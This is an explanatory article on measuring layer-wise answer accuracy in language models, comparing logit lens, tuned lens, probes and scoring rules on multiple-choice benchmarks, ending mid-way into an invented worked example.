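# Layer-wise answer accuracy in language models: how it is measured and how it is used to choose layers to study

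## What is measured, and why at every layer

Layer-wise answer accuracy measures how often a language model has the right answer at each layer of its computation. The model predicts text one piece at a time, computing each prediction in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. It normally gives an answer only after the last layer, but researchers can also read a provisional answer from each earlier one. They do this for a set of questions with known answers and count the correct ones at each layer. The resulting curve of accuracy against depth shows roughly where in the stack the right answer appears. Multiple-choice questions work well for this because each answer is a single letter, so marking it takes no judgement.

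### One question, from prompt to letter

*OLMES*, a standard for testing language models (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), quotes a grade-school science question about what Earth's core mainly consists of. The prompt lists four options (A. basalt, B. iron, C. magma, D. quartz) and ends with "Answer:". The model has to predict the next piece of text, which should be B.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens as an example. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training. The example here uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, the size used by the 32-layer model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

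Each layer then updates the vectors in two steps. An attention block gathers information for each position from that position and the ones before it, as a weighted sum whose weights it computes from the vectors themselves. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Only attention moves anything between positions, so whatever the last token's vector comes to hold about iron or basalt has arrived there through an attention block. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write both steps as additions. If $x_i^{l}$ stands for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

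$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid},l}).$$

(The formulas leave out a rescaling that current models apply before each block.)

Each block adds to the vector and never replaces it, so the vector after any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Its value at one position after a given layer is the hidden state there. Each block's addition stays in the stream unless a later block removes it. The vector has 4,096 numbers at every layer, which makes layer-by-layer measurement possible because researchers can run the model's last step, built for the last hidden state, on any earlier one.

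In that last step, the model predicts the next token from the hidden state at the final position, here the end of "Answer:". Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at "iron" cannot depend on "magma" or "quartz", which come later in the prompt. Only the state at the final position can draw on the whole prompt.

Two operations, normalisation and unembedding, turn this state into a prediction. Normalisation puts the vector on a standard scale. The older form subtracts the mean of the 4,096 numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. Models such as Llama 2 skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. The unembedding is a matrix with 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the normalised state by this matrix gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function converts the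 logits into probabilities that sum to one, without changing their order. The model therefore picks B over the other options if B's logit is higher than those of A, C and D. Some scoring rules also require B's logit to be higher than that of every other token in the vocabulary.

Researchers also have to look up the right token for each answer letter. Most tokenisers treat a letter after a space as a different token from the same letter at the start of a line. Gu and colleagues put a space before each option label, so that the label in the list and the letter in the answer are the same token. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), a study of accuracy curves in four models, labels the options "(A)", "(B)" and so on and ends the prompt with an opening bracket, so that the bare letter comes next.

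### Letters, answer texts and chance

Comparing the probabilities of the option letters is an established way to score a multiple-choice benchmark. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* for the test now known as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects with four options per question. They counted whichever of A, B, C and D had the highest probability after "Answer:" as the model's answer.

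The alternative, called cloze scoring, is to score the option texts. The prompt contains the question without the list of options, and the researcher appends "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" in turn and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the order of the options cannot matter, because the prompt leaves out the other options. But an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense without the others. Long options also tend to score lower than short ones, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers correct for this by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters, or by comparing it with the log-probability of the same text without the question.

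The two formats can give very different accuracies for the same models. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on eight benchmarks in both formats. Average accuracy on MMLU was 63.6% by letter and 40.1% by text. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of a short scene, it was 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by text. Answering by letter is partly a separate skill, which a model may acquire late in training. Gu and colleagues found that OLMo-7B-0424, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered MMLU questions by letter no better than guessing until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although cloze scoring gave a good signal earlier. Letters are convenient for studying individual layers because each is a single token and one pass through the model yields all four scores. But an accuracy curve based on letters measures the model's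 knowledge and its skill at answering by letter together.

Accuracy also has to be compared with the chance level, which is the average score from random guessing. With four options this is 25%, with three 33%, and with five 20%. A model that always answers B also gets 25% on four-option questions if each letter is correct equally often. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MMLU in 2020, its three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, close to chance, while the largest reached 43.9%. Scores near chance are harder to interpret when the sample is small. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal used 100 questions per dataset. On 100 four-option questions, random guessing scores between about 17% and 33% in 19 cases out of 20, so a score of 31% at some layer is hardly evidence that the model is doing better than chance there.

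### Why the last layer is not enough

A benchmark score measures only a model's final output. Two models may both score 72% even if one ranks the right letters first from the middle layers onwards and the other does so only from the second-last layer. When the final answer is wrong, the score also doesn't show whether the right letter ranked first at an earlier layer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, explains reading every layer with a question: if the model had to commit to a prediction at this layer, what would it choose? The usual readout is the logit lens, which applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate hidden state. The result is hypothetical because the model goes on computing after that layer, and a token that ranks first at layer 10 may no longer do so by layer 20.

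The typical curve stays near chance for half of the stack or more, rises steeply within one layer or a few, and then flattens into a plateau. The four models of Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal show the pattern with varying clarity. These are their figures for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge that they cut down to four options per question:

| Model | Layer of the jump | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at the output |
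|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

Only Qwen fully fits the description. Llama and Granite gain another 16 or 17 points after the jump, so their accuracy doesn't really level off. Mistral's accuracy is already well above chance before the jump, by more than sampling error would explain in a sample of 100.

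Accuracy follows a similar curve across layers when the questions have no option letters. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models open questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. At each layer, he averaged the final-position states of all questions that had received the same answer, then checked how often a new question's state was closest to the average for its own answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. The jump came between 47% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. Long before the jump, the states already contained some information about the answer, because the share was above the 6% to 8% obtained with shuffled answers.

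Researchers draw these curves primarily to describe how a model computes. The practice goes back to a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, in which nostalgebraist printed GPT-2's top guess at each layer and saw the guesses converge on the final prediction, often well before the last layer. Researchers can also use the curves to choose which layers to study, since measuring accuracy takes less time than running detailed experiments on every layer. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025), a study of how models change during training, used each layer's benchmark accuracy and two other per-layer scores to choose which layers to examine more closely.

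Layer-wise accuracy can also help make models faster. If the answer is ready at layer 18, a system could stop there and skip the remaining layers, which is called early exit. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) describes a simple version for classification, which unembeds the hidden state after each layer, looks only at the permitted labels, and returns the leading label as soon as its probability passes a threshold. These checks add computation. Kaplan calculates that in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a single unembedding takes about as much computation as five ordinary layers. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that Llama could lose up to 43.75% of its layers and keep competitive accuracy, but stopping at the jump calls for some caution because the table above shows a 17-point gap between accuracy there and at the output.

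### The true answer and the model's own answer

There are two things one can look for in an intermediate state: the answer that is correct, and the answer that the model will end up giving. Let $a_l(s)$ be the option that leads at layer $l$ on question $s$, let $t(s)$ be the correct option, and let $L$ be the last layer. Over $N$ questions,

$$\text{accuracy}_l = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{s : a_l(s) = t(s)\}, \qquad \text{agreement}_l = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{s : a_l(s) = a_L(s)\}.$$

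At the last layer, agreement is 100% by definition, however bad the answers are, while accuracy is the benchmark score. High agreement implies similar accuracy, so a layer that agrees with the output on 95% of questions has an accuracy within 5 points of the output's. But two layers can both score 60% and still give different answers on as many as 80% of the questions, so a flat stretch of an accuracy curve does not prove that the answers have stopped changing.

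On hard questions, a layer's top-ranked option can match the model's final answer far more often than it matches the correct one. Qwen3-4B's final answers were correct on 41% of 100 questions sampled from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. At layer 25, the option it would finally choose had an average rank of 1.05 among the four, so that option already ranked first on at least 95 of the questions. The correct option ranked first on 40%.

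The literature does not consistently distinguish accuracy, measured against the correct answer, from agreement with the model's final answer. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports a "logit lens accuracy" that climbs towards 100%, but it counts a layer as correct when the layer's top three tokens include the model's own final top token. This is a loose form of agreement, and it has to reach 100% at the final layer. In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) also study the model's own prediction, through the saturation layer, after which the top token no longer changes. *The Hard Decision Layer* uses both measures. It finds its layer from the rank of the model's final answer, then reports accuracy against the correct one. To interpret a curve, readers need to check which of the two answers the layers were scored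 against.

Accuracy and agreement with the final output sometimes move in opposite directions. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts containing wrongly labelled examples and found that the middle layers favoured the true label more often than the output did. Accuracy fell in the last layers, while agreement rose to 100%, as it always does at the output.

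Early exit shows how serious the confusion can be. Developers usually judge it by how well the early tokens match what the full model would have produced. Kaplan let a 28-layer Qwen model with 7 billion parameters stop at layer 14 whenever a trained readout there was confident enough. On arithmetic word problems, 87.4% of the early tokens were also probable under the full model, the best result for any of the seven kinds of text he tried. Yet the model solved only twelve of the sixty problems with early exit, compared with all sixty without it. Only perhaps five of the roughly 200 tokens in a response carried the answer, so errors in them barely changed the average.

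## Reading an answer out of an intermediate layer

To measure a layer's accuracy, researchers first have to convert its hidden state into an answer. The conversion method, or readout, can change the accuracy curve even when the model, questions and answer key are the same. Most studies use one of three readouts. The logit lens reuses the model's own last step, the tuned lens applies a learned correction before that step, and a probe replaces the step with a new classifier trained on labelled questions.

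### The logit lens

If $h_l$ is the hidden state at the final position after layer $l$, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token, the model's output logits are $W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L)$. The logit lens puts an earlier state into the same expression:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l).$$

For the question about Earth's core, a layer's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D gets the largest logit. This method requires no training.

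Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what this leaves out. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, the last hidden state is

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F_k,$$

where $F_k$ is the addition made by layer $k$. The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero. A correct reading therefore means that B would win if the remaining layers added nothing.

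A middle layer isn't guaranteed to be readable in this way. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist imagines a model that computes exactly what GPT-2 does, except that each layer first rotates the vector arbitrarily. The rotations would lose no information, but the logit lens would return nonsense. The post gives two reasons why real models tend to avoid this. Each layer computes its input plus a change, so leaving the vector alone is easy to learn. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

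Some models depart from these tendencies. Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

The lens can also be biased towards particular tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large sample of text and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits. In a multiple-choice test, a strong bias towards the letter A at some layer would make A the answer to every question, and accuracy would be at chance even if the hidden states distinguished the questions well.

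### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to fix two faults. One is that zero is an arbitrary stand-in for what the later layers add. If those additions have a non-zero average, the model may rely on it, so the tuned lens adds a learned constant vector $b_l$. The other is that the same information may lie along different directions at different depths. A learned matrix $A_l$ translates from the directions in use at layer $l$ to those the last step expects:

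$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

Each layer has its own pair. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, $A_l$ has about 17 million entries. A new unembedding matrix for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would have more than 600 million entries, and Belrose and colleagues found that training one took longer and often gave worse predictions.

To fit the lens, researchers freeze the model, run it on ordinary text and adjust $A_l$ and $b_l$ until the lens's distribution $q_l$ is close to the model's final distribution $p_L$. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

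$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, q_l) = \sum_v p_L(v)\,\log\frac{p_L(v)}{q_l(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the distributions match, and it is large when the lens gives a low probability to a token that the model considers likely. Belrose and colleagues started from $A_l$ as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

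The tuned lens is trained without an answer key, so training does not reward it for encoding information the model lacks about the questions. But its training target is the model's own final output, so it is built to predict agreement in the sense of the previous section. A correct reading means that the model's final answer can already be predicted well from the intermediate state, and that this answer is right. When the final answer is wrong, a better-fitted lens will show that wrong answer at an earlier layer.

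The tuned lens may also show the final answer too soon. If a prompt asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima, the model may first have to work out that the country is Peru. A state that holds "Peru" is a good predictor of "sol", so training rewards the lens for outputting "sol" from that state. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of detecting hidden behaviours added by further training, mentions this tendency to skip intermediate concepts as an objection to the tuned lens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, the tuned lens skips more aggressively than the logit lens does. The accuracy curve would then rise at a layer where the answer is predictable, possibly some layers before the model has computed it.

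The correction does not always help, either. *LatentLens* (2026) tested both lenses on the positions where a language model receives image data, using four combinations of language model and image encoder. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable positions by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and did worse in the other three.

### How far the readout moves the curve

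In *Darkness Visible*, a study of the last layer of GPT-2 Small, Balogh (2026) applied both lenses to the same 204,800 tokens of encyclopedia text and counted how often each lens's top-ranked token was the actual next token. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, numbered here from 0.

| State read | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
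| Layer 4 | 5.9% | 12.6% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| Layer 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 10 | 34.4% | 37.3% |
| Layer 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The two lenses differ by 8.2 points at layer 6 and agree at the last layer. How much this affects the choice of layer depends on the selection rule. Accuracy first passes 10% at layer 2 under the tuned lens and at layer 6 under the logit lens, a large difference in a twelve-layer model. With a threshold of 20% or 30%, the lenses are only one layer apart. Both curves are steepest between layers 6 and 9, so the location of the main rise hardly depends on the lens, but the shape of the curve after it does. From layer 9 to layer 11, accuracy rises another 9.5 points under the logit lens and only 4.1 under the tuned lens, so a reader of the tuned curve is more likely to see a plateau.

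The first row shows that a tuned lens can itself contribute to the measured accuracy. Before any layer has run, the vector encodes only the current token and its position, so the 3.5% must come mostly from the lens's correction, which has learned what usually follows each token. This would matter little in a multiple-choice test, because every prompt ends with the same colon and a guess based on it would be nearly the same for every question.

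These figures are for running text and a small model from 2019. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) made a similar comparison on newer models, using short factual prompts such as "Paris is the capital of". A prompt counted as correct only if the right token ranked first in the entire vocabulary. Answers appeared two to five layers earlier with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, accuracy on geography prompts was 26.0% with the logit lens and 69.8% with the tuned lens.

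### Trained probes

A probe ignores the unembedding. In the simplest form, a researcher collects hidden states for questions with known answers and fits

$$\text{Probe}_l(h_l) = \text{softmax}(W h_l + c),$$

where $W$ has one row per option and $c$ is a constant for each option. The researcher chooses $W$ and $c$ to give the correct options high probability, then measures accuracy on questions left out of the fitting. (Rana's comparison of each state with the average state for each answer is an even simpler kind of probe.) A correct reading means that the hidden states differ in some way that allows a classifier to pick the right option. Whether the model makes any use of that difference is left open.

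Halawi and colleagues argue that a high logit-lens accuracy implies a high probe accuracy, but not the reverse. The algebra shows why. Under the logit lens, B beats A when

$$(w_B - w_A)\cdot \text{norm}(h_l) > 0,$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the rows of the unembedding for the two letters. This is a linear classifier whose weights the model has fixed in advance. A linear probe on the normalised state may use any weights at all, including these, so the best possible probe is at least as accurate as the lens. The probe may also succeed with a direction that has nothing to do with $w_A$ or $w_B$, and then the lens shows nothing. Halawi and colleagues consider a high lens accuracy the more meaningful result, because it shows that the answer lies along a direction from which the model itself decodes its output.

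In practice, the implication holds only if the probe has enough training data. A four-option probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers has more than 16,000 weights to fit, so a probe trained on a few hundred questions can easily miss a direction that the lens uses without any training.

In Billa's tests on arithmetic prompts at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens got none right, while a small neural network trained on the correct answers to adjust the hidden state before the last step got 88%. On geography prompts, accuracy at the best layer was 28.0% with the lens and 100% with the trained network. Gemma itself answered 60.1% of the geography prompts correctly, so the trained network was far more accurate than the model it was meant to read.

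This could mean that the model holds facts it fails to output, or that the network reading its hidden states learned the task from its training examples. The second explanation is quite possible here, because Billa built the 564 geography prompts from templates with recurring answers, and the answer to 56 of them is "Spanish". If a hidden state identifies only the country and the kind of question, the network can still learn that Spanish is the usual answer for that part of the world. The same can happen with arithmetic, since a state that records only "2 + 5" contains everything needed to work out 7.

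Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They studied probes for grammar, such as one that identifies nouns from their hidden states. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "dog" might get label 7 wherever it occurred. The model cannot have learned these random labels from language, so if the same probe, trained on them, still does well on new sentences, it must have memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang call the real accuracy minus the control accuracy the probe's selectivity. An accuracy of 95% on the real task is good evidence about the model if control accuracy is 30%, but weak evidence if it is 90%.

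A control for multiple-choice questions has to attach its random labels to something that recurs across questions. For example, a researcher could assign a random letter to each answer text or school subject and train the probe to predict it. Shuffling the answer key would give a chance level but little information about how much the probe can learn by itself. New questions would share nothing that the probe could have memorised, so even a very powerful probe would score at chance.

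Probe accuracy also needs to be compared with the chance level. Billa reports that a linear probe scored above 93% at every layer of Gemma, including the first, and attributes this to the hidden state's 2,304 dimensions, which let a linear classifier separate almost any two groups. That would explain a good fit to the training data, but Billa's figures come from cross-validation, which tests on held-out prompts. A simpler explanation may be that the groups were unequal in size. If the probe had to separate the same groups that Billa used for steering (prompts with one chosen answer against all the others), always guessing "other" would score between 88% and 99%, depending on the topic.

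Some probes instead predict whether the model's upcoming answer will be correct. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers on six models. For Llama 2 13B on trivia questions, a classifier using logit-lens statistics from all layers was right 77.9% of the time, and one using tuned-lens statistics 77.5%. The results were probably so close because a classifier trained on top of a lens can learn to correct for the lens's bias. Always guessing the more common outcome would score 59.1%. A layer at 60% on this kind of curve therefore provides almost no information about correctness, though 60% would be well above chance for picking one option out of four.

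### Checking the last layer

Comparing the logit lens's last-layer logits with the model's own on a few prompts takes minutes and can catch programming errors. At $l = L$, the formula for the lens is the same as the formula for the model's output, so the two sets of logits must be equal up to rounding. A tuned lens normally has no correction at the last layer, so it must pass the same test. The test does not work for probes, because a probe does not have to reproduce the model's output at any layer.

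Billa's logit lens does not match the model's own accuracy at the last layer, as it should. Gemma answers 65.7% of the arithmetic prompts correctly, but the lens's accuracy at the last layer is 57.3%. For geography, the figures are 60.1% and 28.0%. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, geography accuracy at the last layer was 0.2% under the logit lens and 57.6% under the tuned lens. Billa attributes the collapse to a mismatch between the final normalisation and the states it is applied to, and takes the tuned lens's success on Qwen as confirmation.

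This kind of mismatch is a problem at intermediate layers, but it cannot explain an error at the last layer. The final normalisation was trained on the last layer's states, and Billa's formulas for the lens and the output are identical at that layer. The calculation must therefore contain a mistake, most likely that the code normalised the last state twice.

It is easy to normalise the last hidden state twice by mistake. Many researchers extract hidden states with Hugging Face's Transformers library. For GPT-2, Llama and similar models, the library returns a list in which only the last state has already gone through the final normalisation, so a loop that normalises every state normalises the last one again. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Last layer hidden state*, a user asks whether GPT-2's last state comes from before or after the normalisation. In another thread, *Outputs.hidden_states[0][-1]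 always returns the same logit regardless of the question*, a user normalises and unembeds every state and finds that the last one does not give the model's output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, avoids the problem by normalising a state only if it is not already the output of a normalisation layer.

A second normalisation does more damage in some models than in others. In models that divide by the root mean square, normalising once multiplies the $i$-th number by a learned scale $\gamma_i$, and normalising twice multiplies it by $\gamma_i^2$, apart from a common factor that doesn't affect the ranking of tokens. If the scales are all equal, the second normalisation doesn't change the ranking. If they differ, it can. Suppose a state has two numbers, 4 and 1, with scales 1 and 3, and that one token's score is the first number and another's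 is the second. After one normalisation the scores are in the ratio 4 to 3, so the first token ranks higher. After two, the ratio is 4 to 9, so the second token ranks higher.

Billa's results for two models with other architectures, Mamba and RWKV, suggest the same explanation. Both show the same drop at the last layer. For three of the five kinds of prompt on each model, lens accuracy peaks at the second-last layer and matches the model's own accuracy to the last digit reported. For example, both figures are 77.0% for Mamba on sequences such as the days of the week. Six exact matches would be very unlikely if another layer of computation remained, but they would be expected if the list held the final state twice, first without normalisation and then with it.

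Double normalisation also fits the tuned lens's success on Qwen, because a learned matrix can undo the extra step by dividing each number by its scale. The same correction should have worked on Gemma, but the tuned lens did not remove the drop there. Either training did not produce the correction or Gemma has a further problem. Double normalisation remains an inference because Billa does not describe how the states were extracted.

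On arithmetic, the error makes Gemma appear to lose more correct answers in its later layers than it does. Its lens accuracy falls from 68.6% at layer 23 to 57.3% at the last layer, but its actual output accuracy is 65.7%, so most of that drop comes from the readout.

### Readouts from 2025 and 2026

One newer approach keeps some of the model's own layers in the readout. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) studied Huginn, a model that runs the same layers repeatedly and then passes the result through two closing layers called the coda. The paper's "coda lens" sends an intermediate state through those two layers before unembedding it. Nostalgebraist had tried something similar for GPT-Neo by keeping the last layer, but according to Belrose and colleagues this only partly worked. If such a lens gives the correct answer, the retained layers can produce it from the intermediate state, but the answer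 may not already be in that state.

The Jacobian lens is a bigger departure. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ and work out how it would shift the last layer's state at that position and at every later position $t'$. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes these shifts. They average it over positions and over a thousand prompts and use the result as the translation matrix:

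$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big).$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, this method is the same as the logit lens, and the two agree at the last layer. The tuned lens also multiplies the state by a matrix, but it uses the matrix that best predicts the final output, while $J_l$ describes how the model responds to changes in the state. In the Lima example, the part of the state that represents Peru should therefore show up as "Peru" if it generally makes the model more likely to say "Peru" at some point.

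The two approaches are mathematically related. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses Stein's identity to connect the averaged Jacobian to the optimal linear readout. By this identity, if hidden states followed a normal distribution, the average slope would equal the slope of the best linear fit. Real hidden states aren't exactly normally distributed, and the paper works out the resulting deviations.

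The Jacobian lens covers everything the model might say from that point on, so its top-ranked token need not be the next one. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a Claude model to count to five, the middle layers showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The lens gave noise in roughly the first third of the model, and the predicted next token took over only in the last few layers. This matters for accuracy curves because, on a multiple-choice question whose answer is B, iron, the middle layers might well show "iron" before any letter. If the scoring rule required B to rank first, the answer would appear to arrive very late.

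It is also unclear how well the method works on small models. The blog post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* compared it with the logit lens on 60 prompts, by how highly each ranked the token that the model finally chose. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. The post's author, a self-described beginner, fitted the matrices on at most 150 texts, while the original work used a thousand prompts. Changing one fitting setting moved the average rank at early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, so some of the deficit may come from the fitting. GPT-2 is also the model for which nostalgebraist devised the logit lens, and a correction has less to improve there than in GPT-Neo or BLOOM.

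## Turning the readout into an accuracy

To get an accuracy from a readout's scores, researchers need a rule for when a layer's answer counts as correct. The choice of rule can change a layer's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points and shift the layer at which the answer seems to appear.

### All tokens or only the letters

Let $z_{l,s}(v)$ be the logit of token $v$ at layer $l$ on question $s$, let $t(s)$ be the correct letter, and let $V$ be the vocabulary. Under full-vocabulary scoring, an answer counts as correct only if the correct letter outscores every other token:

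$$\text{full}_l = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{s : \arg\max_{v \in V} z_{l,s}(v) = t(s)\}.$$

Option-restricted scoring compares only the option letters, $O = \{A, B, C, D\}$:

$$\text{restricted}_l = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{s : \arg\max_{v \in O} z_{l,s}(v) = t(s)\}.$$

Researchers score answers over either the full vocabulary or only the answer options. *Triple Phase Transitions* used the full vocabulary, taking each layer's most probable token as its answer. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal ranked only the four answer letters.

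Full-vocabulary accuracy can never exceed option-restricted accuracy, because a letter that outranks every other token also outranks the other letters. It equals the share of questions on which some letter ranks first, multiplied by the share of those on which that letter is correct. The first factor doesn't depend on knowing the answer. Suppose an ordinary word always ranks first at layer 12, and a letter always ranks first at layer 16 but is unrelated to the question. Full-vocabulary accuracy then rises from 0% to 25%, while option-restricted accuracy stays at 25%. Something like this happens in real models, where letters can rise in the ranking before the model favors the correct one.

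Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, scored the final outputs of several models on MMLU both ways:

| Model | Option-restricted accuracy | A letter ranks first | Full-vocabulary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 9.5% | 6.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 68.9% | 85.9% | 61.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 65.1% | 27.6% | 21.6% |
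| Phi-4-14B | 76.4% | 10.7% | 8.9% |

Three of the four models score below 25% under full-vocabulary scoring because they tend to begin their responses with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is A". A model that picks tokens at random would score close to zero under this method, so a score of 6% is not worse than chance.

An answer stem, a short phrase such as "my answer is:" placed at the start of the model's reply, removes most of this problem because a letter is the natural next token after it. With a stem, a letter ranked first on 99.3% of MMLU questions for Llama-3.1-8B, and full-vocabulary accuracy rose to 64.0%. Full-vocabulary and option-restricted accuracy should then differ by at most 0.7 points, yet the option-restricted figure with the stem is 68.4%. The two evaluations must have differed in some other way, perhaps in which versions of a letter they accepted.

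Option-restricted scoring has the opposite weakness. It always returns a letter, even if all four rank below thousands of other tokens. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, recommend checking the option mass, the total probability of the permitted answers' first tokens. In their main experiment, the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. On 118 of 120 prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was a letter, which would answer the quoted question instead of the one asked. The five numbers had a median total probability of about $10^{-15}$, but restricted scoring still produced a forecast every time. In a larger test with three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance at identifying the questions that the reader answered correctly.

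Scores can still be informative when the option mass is tiny. Guo and colleagues also examined a common confidence measure, in which a model is asked whether its own answer is true. On trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability below one in ten million. Yet when the researchers compared only these two tokens, a correct answer got a higher score than an incorrect one in 86% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. In middle layers, too, all four answer letters often rank far below other tokens. Option mass is therefore worth plotting next to the accuracy curve, but a low value is not a reason to discard a layer.

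### Calibrated accuracy

Option-restricted scores can still mislead if one label gets a high score whatever the question. Halawi and colleagues show this for a task where the correct label depends on whether one sentence restates another. The model tended to give "True" a higher probability than "False" whether or not the second sentence was restated.

Their remedy is to compare each label with its own typical score. With two possible labels, an answer counts as correct if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. With $k$ labels, it has to be above the $\frac{k-1}{k}$ quantile. If $p_{l,s}(v)$ is the probability of label $v$ at layer $l$ on question $s$, and $Q_{l,v}$ gives the quantiles of that label's probabilities over all questions, then

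$$\text{calibrated}_l = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\left\{s : p_{l,s}(t(s)) > Q_{l,t(s)}\!\left(\tfrac{k-1}{k}\right)\right\}.$$

With four answer letters, a question counts as correct if the probability of its correct letter is in the top quarter of that letter's values across all the questions. This keeps the chance level at 25%, because a score unrelated to the question lands in its top quarter one time in four. It also means each letter should be the correct answer equally often. If C is the answer to 40 questions out of 100, at most 25 of those 40 can count as correct, however good the model is.

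Without calibration, early-layer accuracy in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was much noisier, and on some datasets it was no better than the baseline. The main finding, that middle layers were more accurate than the output after wrongly labelled examples, held on most datasets with or without calibration.

A calibrated score does not describe what the model would output, because the model applies no such correction. Calibrated accuracy at the last layer can therefore differ from the benchmark score. Whether a question counts as correct also depends on the other questions in the dataset. Calibration is in effect a very small probe that fits one threshold per letter at each layer, although it needs no answer key.

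### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. The correct answer is C. Each cell gives a letter's logit on this question, followed in brackets by that letter's median logit over the dataset.

| Layer | A | B | C | D | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
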